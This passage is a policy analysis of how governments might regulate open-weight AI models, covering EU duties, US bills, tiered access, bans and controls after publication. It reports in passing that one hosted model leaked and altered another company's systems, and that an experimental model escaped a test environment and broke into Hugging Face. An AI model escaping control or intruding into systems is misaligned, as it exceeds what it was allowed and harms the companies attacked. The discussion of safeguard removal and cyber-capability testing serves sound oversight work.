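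- **Red:** The developer should suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again.

The rule for the green zone is the most valuable part of the framework, because it applies to what the model could become. The framework is less helpful on the boundaries between zones. It takes its "red lines" from a companion document and otherwise relies on an overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

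Tse and colleagues' proposal also reintroduces a moving baseline. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model that would have needed intensive testing in 2026 could qualify for light checks a year or two later without being any safer. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold, but a fixed list of capabilities that always require full testing would protect better.

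Finally, the framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of a model, because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. That is defensible as a statement about marginal risk, but it leaves a developer without guidance on a danger that its own model may pose.

### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's rules are binding, and they treat open and hosted models much the same when those models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documents for regulators, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The hypothetical open-weight lab in the earlier comparison would therefore have the same safety duties as a developer of hosted models, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model did not belong in this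 category. The Commission set August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines.

The Code of Practice offers developers one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Its safety framework must be final at least two weeks before the model reaches the market.

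The Code has no separate test for open release, but its general rules on testing come close to requiring worst-case tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring developers to bring out a model's abilities with the best available methods, which must match what likely misusers could do. Further training is one of the examples. A developer could argue that this example is irrelevant to a hosted model that nobody outside the company can retrain, but it would have a hard time explaining why it hadn't tried further training on a model whose weights it planned to publish.

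Developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if they can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model has already proved "comparably safe". The second exemption makes sense for a minor update, but regulators should apply it cautiously to open releases. If each new model needs only to be about as safe as the previous one, small declines in safety can add up. A hosted model's safety record is also weak evidence about what will happen once people can retrain it.

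The bigger gap is in coverage. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would be:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 7.6 × 10^24 operations

Chips never run at full speed for that long, so the true figure is probably well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore probably would not have required anyone to test the open model that has the most thorough published worst-case tests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, but only after somebody has noticed them.

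### Whether the US government should review open models

The voluntary review that the Trump administration set up in 2026 apparently leaves out open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign originally responded to some officials' suggestions of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from safety reviews.

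Meta's plans show how odd the exemption for open models is. During security testing, a contractor's mistake let its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. As of August 2026, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The government's review would cover 1.1 but not 1.2, even though Meta could never withdraw 1.2 once its weights were public.

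Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did, and the result will still be useful after release. This answers the common objection that review is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards later. MacCarthy replies instead that people can remove the safeguards from closed models too, but this is a weaker answer because a closed model's host can stop them.

MacCarthy's evidence of danger is also weaker than it looks. In one demonstration, a Chinese open model without safeguards answered a question about making a virus to start a pandemic. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, this identifies a threat but doesn't establish a marginal risk, because it doesn't show whether the answer was correct or whether a search engine would have provided it. This uncertainty is a reason to test such models properly.

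The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, wants policymakers to stop treating open models as the problem and to use evidence to manage the risks of capable models. This position is compatible with a review before release, and arguably requires one, because the government can't judge the evidence on a model that nobody has tested.

A review may be hard to apply fairly to foreign developers. If only American companies had to submit their open models, American businesses could switch to unreviewed Chinese models. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the US market for all models, open or closed, and believes this would also give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China.

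## Setting the rule for open release

Worst-case tests give a government some idea of what a model could do once other people have its weights. The government still needs a rule for how to act on the results. Legislators, researchers and companies have proposed five main kinds of rule, and a law can combine several of them.

| Rule | What happens when a developer wants to publish | What the rule depends on |
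|---|---|---|
| One rule for all models | The developer assesses the model again and reports the results | An assessment that comes early enough to matter |
| Permission | A regulator says yes or no | Competent staff and firm deadlines |
| Tiers and delays | The answer depends on the model's tier, or on how long people have used it through a host | Clear boundaries |
| Exemption or safe harbour | The developer has fewer duties, or gets something in return for publishing | A sensible cut-off |
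| Ban above a danger threshold | The developer keeps the weights private | A fixed threshold and a way to lift the ban |

### Publication as a trigger for a new assessment

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, neither exempts open models nor places special restrictions on them. It treats publishing a model's weights as one of several changes that can make the model riskier. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and "releasing a model weight".

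This approach is appealing because it treats developers alike. Publishing a model removes a host's safeguards, so the developer has to reassess the risks, just as it would after adding a risky feature to a hosted product. The law also doesn't have to define "open source", a label that companies already use loosely.

The developer must publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments before or when it deploys the modified model. The Under Secretary can order a very large developer to get a further assessment from a licensed verifier. A verifier must report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer holds.

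All this can easily come too late. Suppose a very large developer has hosted a model since January with safeguards its verifier considers adequate. On June 1 it publishes the weights and the report together. The verifier immediately decides that its approval no longer holds, but the weights are already public.

1. By June 8, the verifier sends a new report to the developer and the Under Secretary.
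2. By June 15, the developer tells the verifier what it intends to do.
3. By June 22, the verifier says whether that is enough.
4. By June 29, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary.

Everyone has met the deadlines, and the weights have been public for four weeks. At the 3 million downloads a month that gpt-oss-120b reached, people would have downloaded the model about 2.8 million times. Requiring the same steps before publication would delay release by about a month and wouldn't require a permit. This is probably the most useful change Congress could make to the bill's treatment of open models.

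The definition of a substantial modification is also circular. A developer could decide that its model needs no risk assessment, and that publishing the weights is therefore not a substantial modification. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria and could state that publishing weights always counts as one. The criteria should also mention weights shipped on a phone or laptop, because a skilled owner may be able to copy them. A draft statute by Dean Ball lists this "on-device distribution" separately from open-weights release and hosted access.

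Smaller frontier developers could publish weights without assessing the risk. Their reports must cover any assessments made under a safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A small developer's report could include a release date, a contact address, a list of supported languages and a few similar items, with nothing on risk. This matters particularly for open release, because a laboratory that gives its models away may never earn the $50 million that would help make it "large".

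The main objection to this approach is that a developer could publish a damning assessment and the weights on the same afternoon. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce a way to prevent this through an emergency order, which can apply to particular "means or channels of access". The Secretary could forbid publication of the weights and leave the hosted service running. But the Secretary would first have to conclude that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and it is hard to act before a release without advance notice.

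A later order would achieve much less because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would cover versions of the model that other people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed, but a stranger with a copy could ignore it.

One clause in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter on open models than it looks. The clause leaves out information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but other foundation models don't count as "elsewhere". A developer could therefore excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's open model. This helps to stop each release from becoming the excuse for the next. Unfortunately, another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable model says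 is publicly available. The drafters need to decide whether the output of other models counts as publicly available and apply the same answer to both parts.

### Permission to publish

A permit would solve the timing problem, because nobody could publish a model until an official had looked at the evidence. The best argument for it is that nobody can withdraw published weights. A government could therefore reasonably require permission to publish a model while letting companies host the same model without permission.

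A permit system depends on other parts of the regime, including reliable worst-case tests and people who can judge them. It also has to exempt most models. CFG reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. If 1% of them needed a permit and each review took 20 working days of staff time, the total would be 40,000 working days, or about 180 people working for a year. A small team could handle the reviews if permits were required only for the first publication of each model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

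Critics of permits worry that volunteers and small companies would give up rather than apply. A high compute threshold addresses most of this worry, since volunteers don't train models with 10^26 operations. It doesn't prevent arbitrary refusals, which are reasonable to fear after the unpublished reviews of summer 2026. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, and they matter more for open release than for hosted models because some applicants will be giving the model away and have little money for a long dispute.

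#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the newest federal proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline, describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

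The bill would be much stricter if it required federal permission to publish weights, or made developers liable for later versions that other people create. The sponsors' announcement mentions neither. As the sponsors describe it, the bill is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a licensing regime. But sponsors tend to describe their bills favorably, so any claim about permission or liability has to rest on specific clauses of the draft.

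A rule requires permission if it makes publication unlawful until an official approves it. If a developer must hand over test results a month early but can publish when the month ends, the rule imposes only a waiting period. Maloy's remark that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide use would fit either kind of rule. General requirements on monitoring and shutdown can also ban open release indirectly, as in the Center for AI Policy's model bill.

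If the original developer were liable for every later version of its model, careful testing would offer no protection, and a cautious company would probably stop publishing its models. Limiting liability to harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented would still give it a reason to run worst-case tests.

Jacobs also describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections. If a single large state restricted the publication of open models and the courts allowed it, that state's rule would in practice apply to the whole country, because a company can't keep a published file out of one state as it can a hosted model.

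### Tiers and delays

CFG wants developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed. It notes that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. But it rejects a single rule for everything called "open". Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. One was a small model that seems to have been built mainly to be cheap, while another came from a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. Tiered rules would let a government leave the first kind of model alone and concentrate on the second.

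Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn the idea into a detailed scheme:

| Tier | Purpose | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Open | Broad, and can be anonymous |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Open or restricted, depending on capability | Registration and identity checks for the more capable systems |
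| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most demanding and consequential work | Never available to the public | Vetted organisations only, with records of use |

The scheme assesses a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. It then assigns the system to the highest tier that any of these indicates. A moderately capable model could go into the top tier because it works for long periods with authority to take real actions.

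The scheme suits hosted systems better than published weights. Published weights have no fixed level of autonomy, because anyone can connect them to other software and let them run for days. If the regulator rates the model as its developer built it, the rating will be too low for the systems some users build. If it assumes the most autonomous system anyone could build, many middle-tier models will move to the top tier, and their developers will lose the right to publish them. The declared purpose is even less useful, because people who download a model can use it for something else.

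Toh and Jain also propose giving a system the narrowest access in its tier, or temporarily moving it up a tier, if someone has shown that its safeguards can be removed. People can do this cheaply to nearly every open model, so a strict regulator could close most of the middle tier. Under a better rule, regulators would ignore safeguards that won't survive publication and assess how dangerous the model is without them. Toh and Jain partly accept this, saying that tests of dangerous capabilities should carry the most weight in setting the boundary with the top tier.

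Toh and Jain discuss three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Legislators have the authority to set thresholds, but they act slowly. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation publishing common criteria. That seems right for the difficult cases, but a compute threshold is an easy way to decide which models the body needs to examine.

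#### How much time a delay buys

Delaying publication until after a period of hosted use, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, is simpler than a system of tiers. But it makes monitoring and incident reports much more important, because they become the evidence for deciding whether to publish. If a host keeps poor records, or has a commercial reason to overlook problems, the regulator learns little from the delay.

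Defenders can also use the time to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. How much time they get depends on how soon another developer publishes a comparable model. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A 12-month delay would give defenders the full 12 months if rivals took 22 months to catch up, but only 5 months if one caught up in 5. The gap has narrowed since then, so a regulator should expect a long delay to give defenders less time than the law specifies.

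A fixed delay holds back harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The usual answer is to shorten the delay for a model that does well in worst-case tests and extend it if hosted use reveals a serious problem. The length then depends on judgement, so a law that allows extensions should require the regulator to give reasons for each one.

### Exemptions and the limits of control

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models. According to Slater's summary in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), the signatories argue that such models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can improve security, so policymakers should address real risks with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

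Masnick (2026) reports that Nvidia put the letter together while the Trump administration was considering a ban or limits on open models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence drew attention, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good.

Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and Microsoft rents out servers, so both gain when more customers can run the same weights. Anthropic had never published a model's weights, and it gains when customers have to go to the developer. The arguments still need to be judged on their merits. The signatories' request for targeted measures is easily compatible with a duty to test before publication.

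Slater offers a more useful principle, that each person's duties should match what that person knows and controls. Many bills assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can supervise its use, but open-source projects often have no such company. Slater objects to rules that make developers monitor and control what strangers later do with their work, but doesn't think open-source projects should be exempt from regulation.

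Slater's principle supports strict duties before an open release and light ones afterwards, because before publication the developer has complete control over the weights and knows more about the model than anyone else. Light duties alone could reward a developer for giving up control, since one that publishes its weights has less to monitor than one that keeps them.

#### How California changed its rules

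California has already rewritten a technology law because of open-source objections, although that law concerns children's ages rather than frontier AI. The Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask users for their age or birth date when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Slater explains that this requirement makes sense for Apple or Microsoft. But small teams or volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible if they had only contributed code to a larger product.

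After developers and users complained, legislators revised the text to clarify that it covered finished consumer products but not their components. They also exempted anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets others "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The exemption for components would transfer well to AI, because someone who contributes a small piece of code to a training program can't assess the finished model. The exemption based on the copyright licence would be a mistake for AI. When a small Linux project doesn't supply an age signal, Apple and Microsoft can still supply one to most users, but if a frontier developer skips its worst-case tests, nobody else knows the model as well or has the same chance to act before publication. A wealthy company could also avoid the law by choosing a generous copyright licence.

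The changes to S.B. 1047 had a different weakness, the compute-based limit on responsibility that Jeremy Howard's Qwen example exposed. Lawmakers listened to open-source developers in both cases. The age law was easier to fix because lawmakers could move the duty to companies able to perform it.

#### Where the EU exemption ends

The EU exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and their licence must let people use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

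Open-source developers had wanted more. While the EU was drafting the Act, EleutherAI published requests that included confirmation that people could develop open components together and post them publicly without falling under the Act's requirements, and duties on foundation models that took account of open development.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer's duties rise sharply at the computing threshold. A developer that publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations normally gets the exemption. If it uses a third more computing power, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, it normally loses the exemption and takes on the full safety duties. The Commission can make this change less abrupt by moving the threshold or designating smaller models as posing systemic risk, but a developer just below the threshold still has a strong reason to stay there.

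According to CFG, the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. This is close to Slater's principle, and it applies the heaviest duties while the developer can still act on them.

#### A reward for publishing

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) goes further than an exemption and would reward companies for publishing. Leading American developers want legal protection from antitrust law, known as a safe harbour, so that they can work together on security threats and against theft and distillation of their models. The brief would grant it to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have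 to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The paper describes this as a pact with a security side and a competition side. It argues that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and choose Chinese models instead. A schedule would solve this problem. A company would also need a good reason to keep its weights private, rather than to release them.

The deal then depends on the evaluation, so it needs a careful rule for a model that fails. If the company keeps its antitrust protection after a failure, it may be happy to fail when it never wanted to publish, but if it loses the protection, it will press the evaluator for a pass. Failing a safe model is a less serious mistake than passing a dangerous one, because the company can still publish the safe model later. The company should therefore keep its protection after an honest failure, provided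 that it doesn't choose its own evaluator. The agreement also has to define "capable", or a company could meet the schedule by publishing a model that nobody wants.

### A ban above a danger threshold

The best-known case for keeping some models closed is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. They accepted that openness had usually done more good than harm in software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".

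When thousands of people can read a program's code, defenders usually benefit more than attackers, because someone finds the fault and everyone can install the repair. Seger and colleagues argue that releasing highly capable models may instead favour attackers, who can remove safeguards or retrain the models for harm, while repairs never reach every copy. They also point out that access to the weights helps attackers find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Researchers, meanwhile, need a lot of time and money to find a model's faults, and often have no simple way to fix them.

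The argument doesn't apply equally to all harms. In computer security, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their programs. In biology, defenders can't repair the human body that way, and vaccines take time. A ban based on biological capability is therefore easier to justify than one based on hacking ability, although a large enough jump in hacking ability could also overwhelm defenders.

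The word "initially" matters for the design of a ban, because Seger and colleagues think a model could become safe to publish later, as safeguards improve and society gets better at withstanding attacks. A legislature that follows them should require a review at fixed intervals and tell developers what would have to change for the ban to be lifted. Otherwise officials will have little reason to lift it, since they would be blamed for a disaster and get no credit for a useful release. Toh and Jain are stricter, because a system in their top tier stays closed for as long as it remains there.

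A ban on open release also makes security against theft much more important, since a thief could publish the model that the developer is forbidden to release. The public becomes more dependent on a few hosts, so the rules may have to deal with unfair refusals of service. In the United States, the ban would probably be challenged under free-speech law.

#### Substitutes for publication

The main objection to a ban is that it would leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. Seger and colleagues take this seriously and look for other ways to get what openness provides:

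| Benefit of openness | Their substitute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the model | Special access for researchers and auditors | People whom the developer doesn't approve |
| Faster useful research | Staged release, secure collaboration and access suited to particular projects | Work that nobody thought to ask permission for |
| Less control by a few companies | Democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI | The freedom to leave the host and run the model alone |

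The final column is a judgement, though Seger and colleagues also admit that the substitutes have shortcomings. Access for auditors is the strongest of the three, because a law can require it and an independent body can choose who gets it. Democratic oversight is the weakest, because a citizen who can vote on a company's policy still loses access if the company or a government switches the model off.

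Opponents of a ban can also cite the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions on open weights, as Toh and Jain report. But the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and to act as models improved. A threshold that no current open model reaches would fit both parts of that advice. It would impose little burden today, and developers would know about the limit before they spent money on a model they couldn't publish.

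### What a strict rule would cost

Open models are clearly valuable, but their value is hard to measure. CFG found few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy, so it turned to related fields. One study projected that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national income worldwide in the long run. Another estimated that open science was worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply.

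These figures show that openness can be very valuable, but they are almost no help in estimating how much value would be lost under a rule for frontier models. Open-source software would remain legal under all five options, and most of the GitHub projects probably don't need the most dangerous model in the world. A legislator needs to know how much better the best downloadable model would be without the rule than with it, and nobody seems to have estimated that.

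The evidence on competition is more direct. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of the computing. To illustrate with invented prices, the computing for a million tokens might cost $1. A developer with the only copy of a model might charge $4, while ten competing hosts might charge $1.20. A business that uses a billion tokens a month would save $2,800 monthly.

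Someone still has to pay for training. If every host charges $1.20 and spends $1 on computing, the remaining 20 cents won't recover the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier model may cost. The developer then needs other income, such as from selling chips or cloud services, or it has to wait to publish a model until it has earned most of its money from hosted access. This is one reason delayed release might suit companies as well as regulators. A ban on open release that covers only the newest and most dangerous models may also reduce competition less than it seems to, because companies have commercial reasons to keep many of those models private anyway.

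A strict rule harms some users more than others. A business that can use a hosted model loses some bargaining power and may pay more. Hospitals, foreign governments and researchers that need the weights may have to settle for an older open model.

A regulator could help some of these users by letting a developer give copies to approved organisations. Toh and Jain allow such restricted downloads in their middle tier. But each copy is another chance for a leak like LLaMA's. Restricted copies therefore make sense for a model whose publication would be regrettable but tolerable. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to let approved users work with the weights on secure machines that prevent copying.

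## Controls that remain after publication, and models from abroad

Secure machines protect a model only while its weights are private. Developers, most of them Chinese, have already published the weights of many capable models. Regulators cannot recall those files, but they can still act on the businesses that store, run and sell the models, and help protect the people an attacker might target.

### Where a regulator can still act

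| Point of control | What a rule could do | Who would get round it | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Make sites remove listed models | Anyone who finds a mirror site or a file-sharing network | Researchers lose a reliable, documented copy |
| Cloud providers | Make them check customers and stop offering listed models | Owners of their own chips, and customers of foreign clouds | Less privacy and fewer cheap models |
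| Chips | Limit computing that a chip can't account for | Owners of older chips and ordinary laptops | Monitoring of legitimate work |
| Commercial deployers and sellers | Make them test models, keep records and pay for harm | People who never offer a product | Paperwork and insurance |
| Public procurement | Make a safety standard a condition of government contracts | Companies that don't sell to the government | Higher prices for public bodies |
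| Security patches | Repair the flaws that a model could exploit | Attackers who strike before users install the repair | Frequent updates, some of which break things |

A download site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the site would need another way to find modified versions among the models it hosts. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes.

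Cloud providers are a better place to intervene, at least for the largest models, which need several expensive chips to run. A provider can easily stop offering a model, but it is harder for it to find out what customers run on rented chips without inspecting their work. Rules on rented chips therefore mostly rely on checking who the customer is.

Providers seem to do little testing of the open models they offer. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves the safety assessment to the customer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) both recommend that policymakers concentrate on the firms that provide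 access to models, although the first calls for tighter controls on chip exports and the second calls for the United States to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

Gomes would put the main controls in the chips. In a scheme called attestation, a chip produces cryptographic proof of what it is running, and work without such proof gets only limited computing power. This might catch someone who runs thousands of copies of a model at once. It would do little to stop people removing safeguards, which takes so little computing that a limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent a lot of ordinary research. Older chips can't take part in the scheme. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card also match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings.

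Companies that build products on published weights are easy to find and have money to lose. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make them liable for harm from a modified model. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the source, version, licence, hash, hosting location and owner of every base model, fine-tuned version and adapter they use. A bank can manage this compliance work, but a five-person company may decide that it outweighs the benefits of using open models.

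Procurement works slowly but can spread a standard well beyond government. SP 800-171, a US guideline for protecting sensitive unclassified information, began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. According to Just Security, standards for testing AI models could follow the same path, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could test models regularly for an estimated $60 million a year.

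Patching is the only control in the table that protects people from an attacker who already has the weights and runs them offline, but it has to get faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet shipped them to users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was, and a model can now cheaply turn that information into an attack. Makers of critical software could ship updates sooner after publishing a fix, or keep the fix private until the update is ready.

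Some organisations can't install updates quickly. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

### Enforcing a ban on open weights

A government could forbid companies to host certain weights, or forbid anyone to possess them. Officials can enforce a hosting ban against a few dozen large businesses, but to enforce a possession ban they would have to inspect private computers.

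Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures against Chinese open models that the administration considered in 2025: putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, issuing a security warning, using powers over supply chains, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. The ideas came back in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.

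Placing a laboratory on the Entity List seems unlikely to cut off American access to its models, although Axios reports that it effectively would. The list restricts exports to a company. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is already on it, yet Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu's models into their products.

The supply-chain powers could do more, and Just Security gives two precedents for using them. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the antivirus software of one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence services. In 2025 the department prohibited a whole category of connected-car technology from suppliers subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule modelled on either could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese servers.

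Neither would have much effect on someone who already has a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes the obstacles. People can download weights from mirror sites and torrents, and a company can run them in a data centre with no internet connection. It can also fine-tune a Chinese model on its own data, compress it or distil it until it is hard to say where the foreign model ends. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Legislators would have to settle both questions in the statute before anyone could enforce it.

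A ban would raise costs for the people most likely to obey it, who are also those with the least intention of misusing a model. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that using GLM-5.2 and Kimi helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, even as it used more tokens. At the prices Tom's Hardware gives, a business that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $870 to use DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50,000 to use Anthropic's Fable 5. That gap is a worse guide to the loss than Coinbase's experience. It exaggerates the loss because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and cheaper American ones exist.

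Restricting open models could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but this required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim from the attacker. The company then ran the open model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. Lawfare reports that the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days.

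TechRepublic found no blanket ban in force as of July 28, 2026. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" instead, through procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Such informal pressure is easy to apply, but it gives a company no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal. Critics found the same defects in the unofficial licensing of hosted models that summer.

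Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". The published file is a poor chokepoint because US export law largely exempts published information.

### How far open models trail closed ones

American limits on open release look less useful because they don't stop developers abroad from publishing their models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. How much this matters depends on how soon those models match the best closed ones.

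In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how it got the figure:

1. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. That is a gap of four months.
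2. AISI then let the models loose on simulated company networks. The main one requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which makes the gap just under seven months.

AISI trusts the first result more, because it tested the models on many more tasks than simulated networks. It didn't try to tune the open models for the tests, so a determined attacker could probably get slightly better performance from them. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is least reliable for the most dangerous capabilities. AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release, although the developer may have had the model for months by then.

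The gap matters more because many more people can afford to use an ability by the time it reaches open models. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well.

Other estimates are broadly similar:

| Source | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
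| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI gaps are based on the release dates of the closed models CAISI judged similar, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

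Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a very large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so this result indicates a threat to small, badly protected businesses more than to well-run companies.

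AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the jump that closed ones made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied, open models would match it between August and November 2026.

### Whether restriction moves the problem elsewhere

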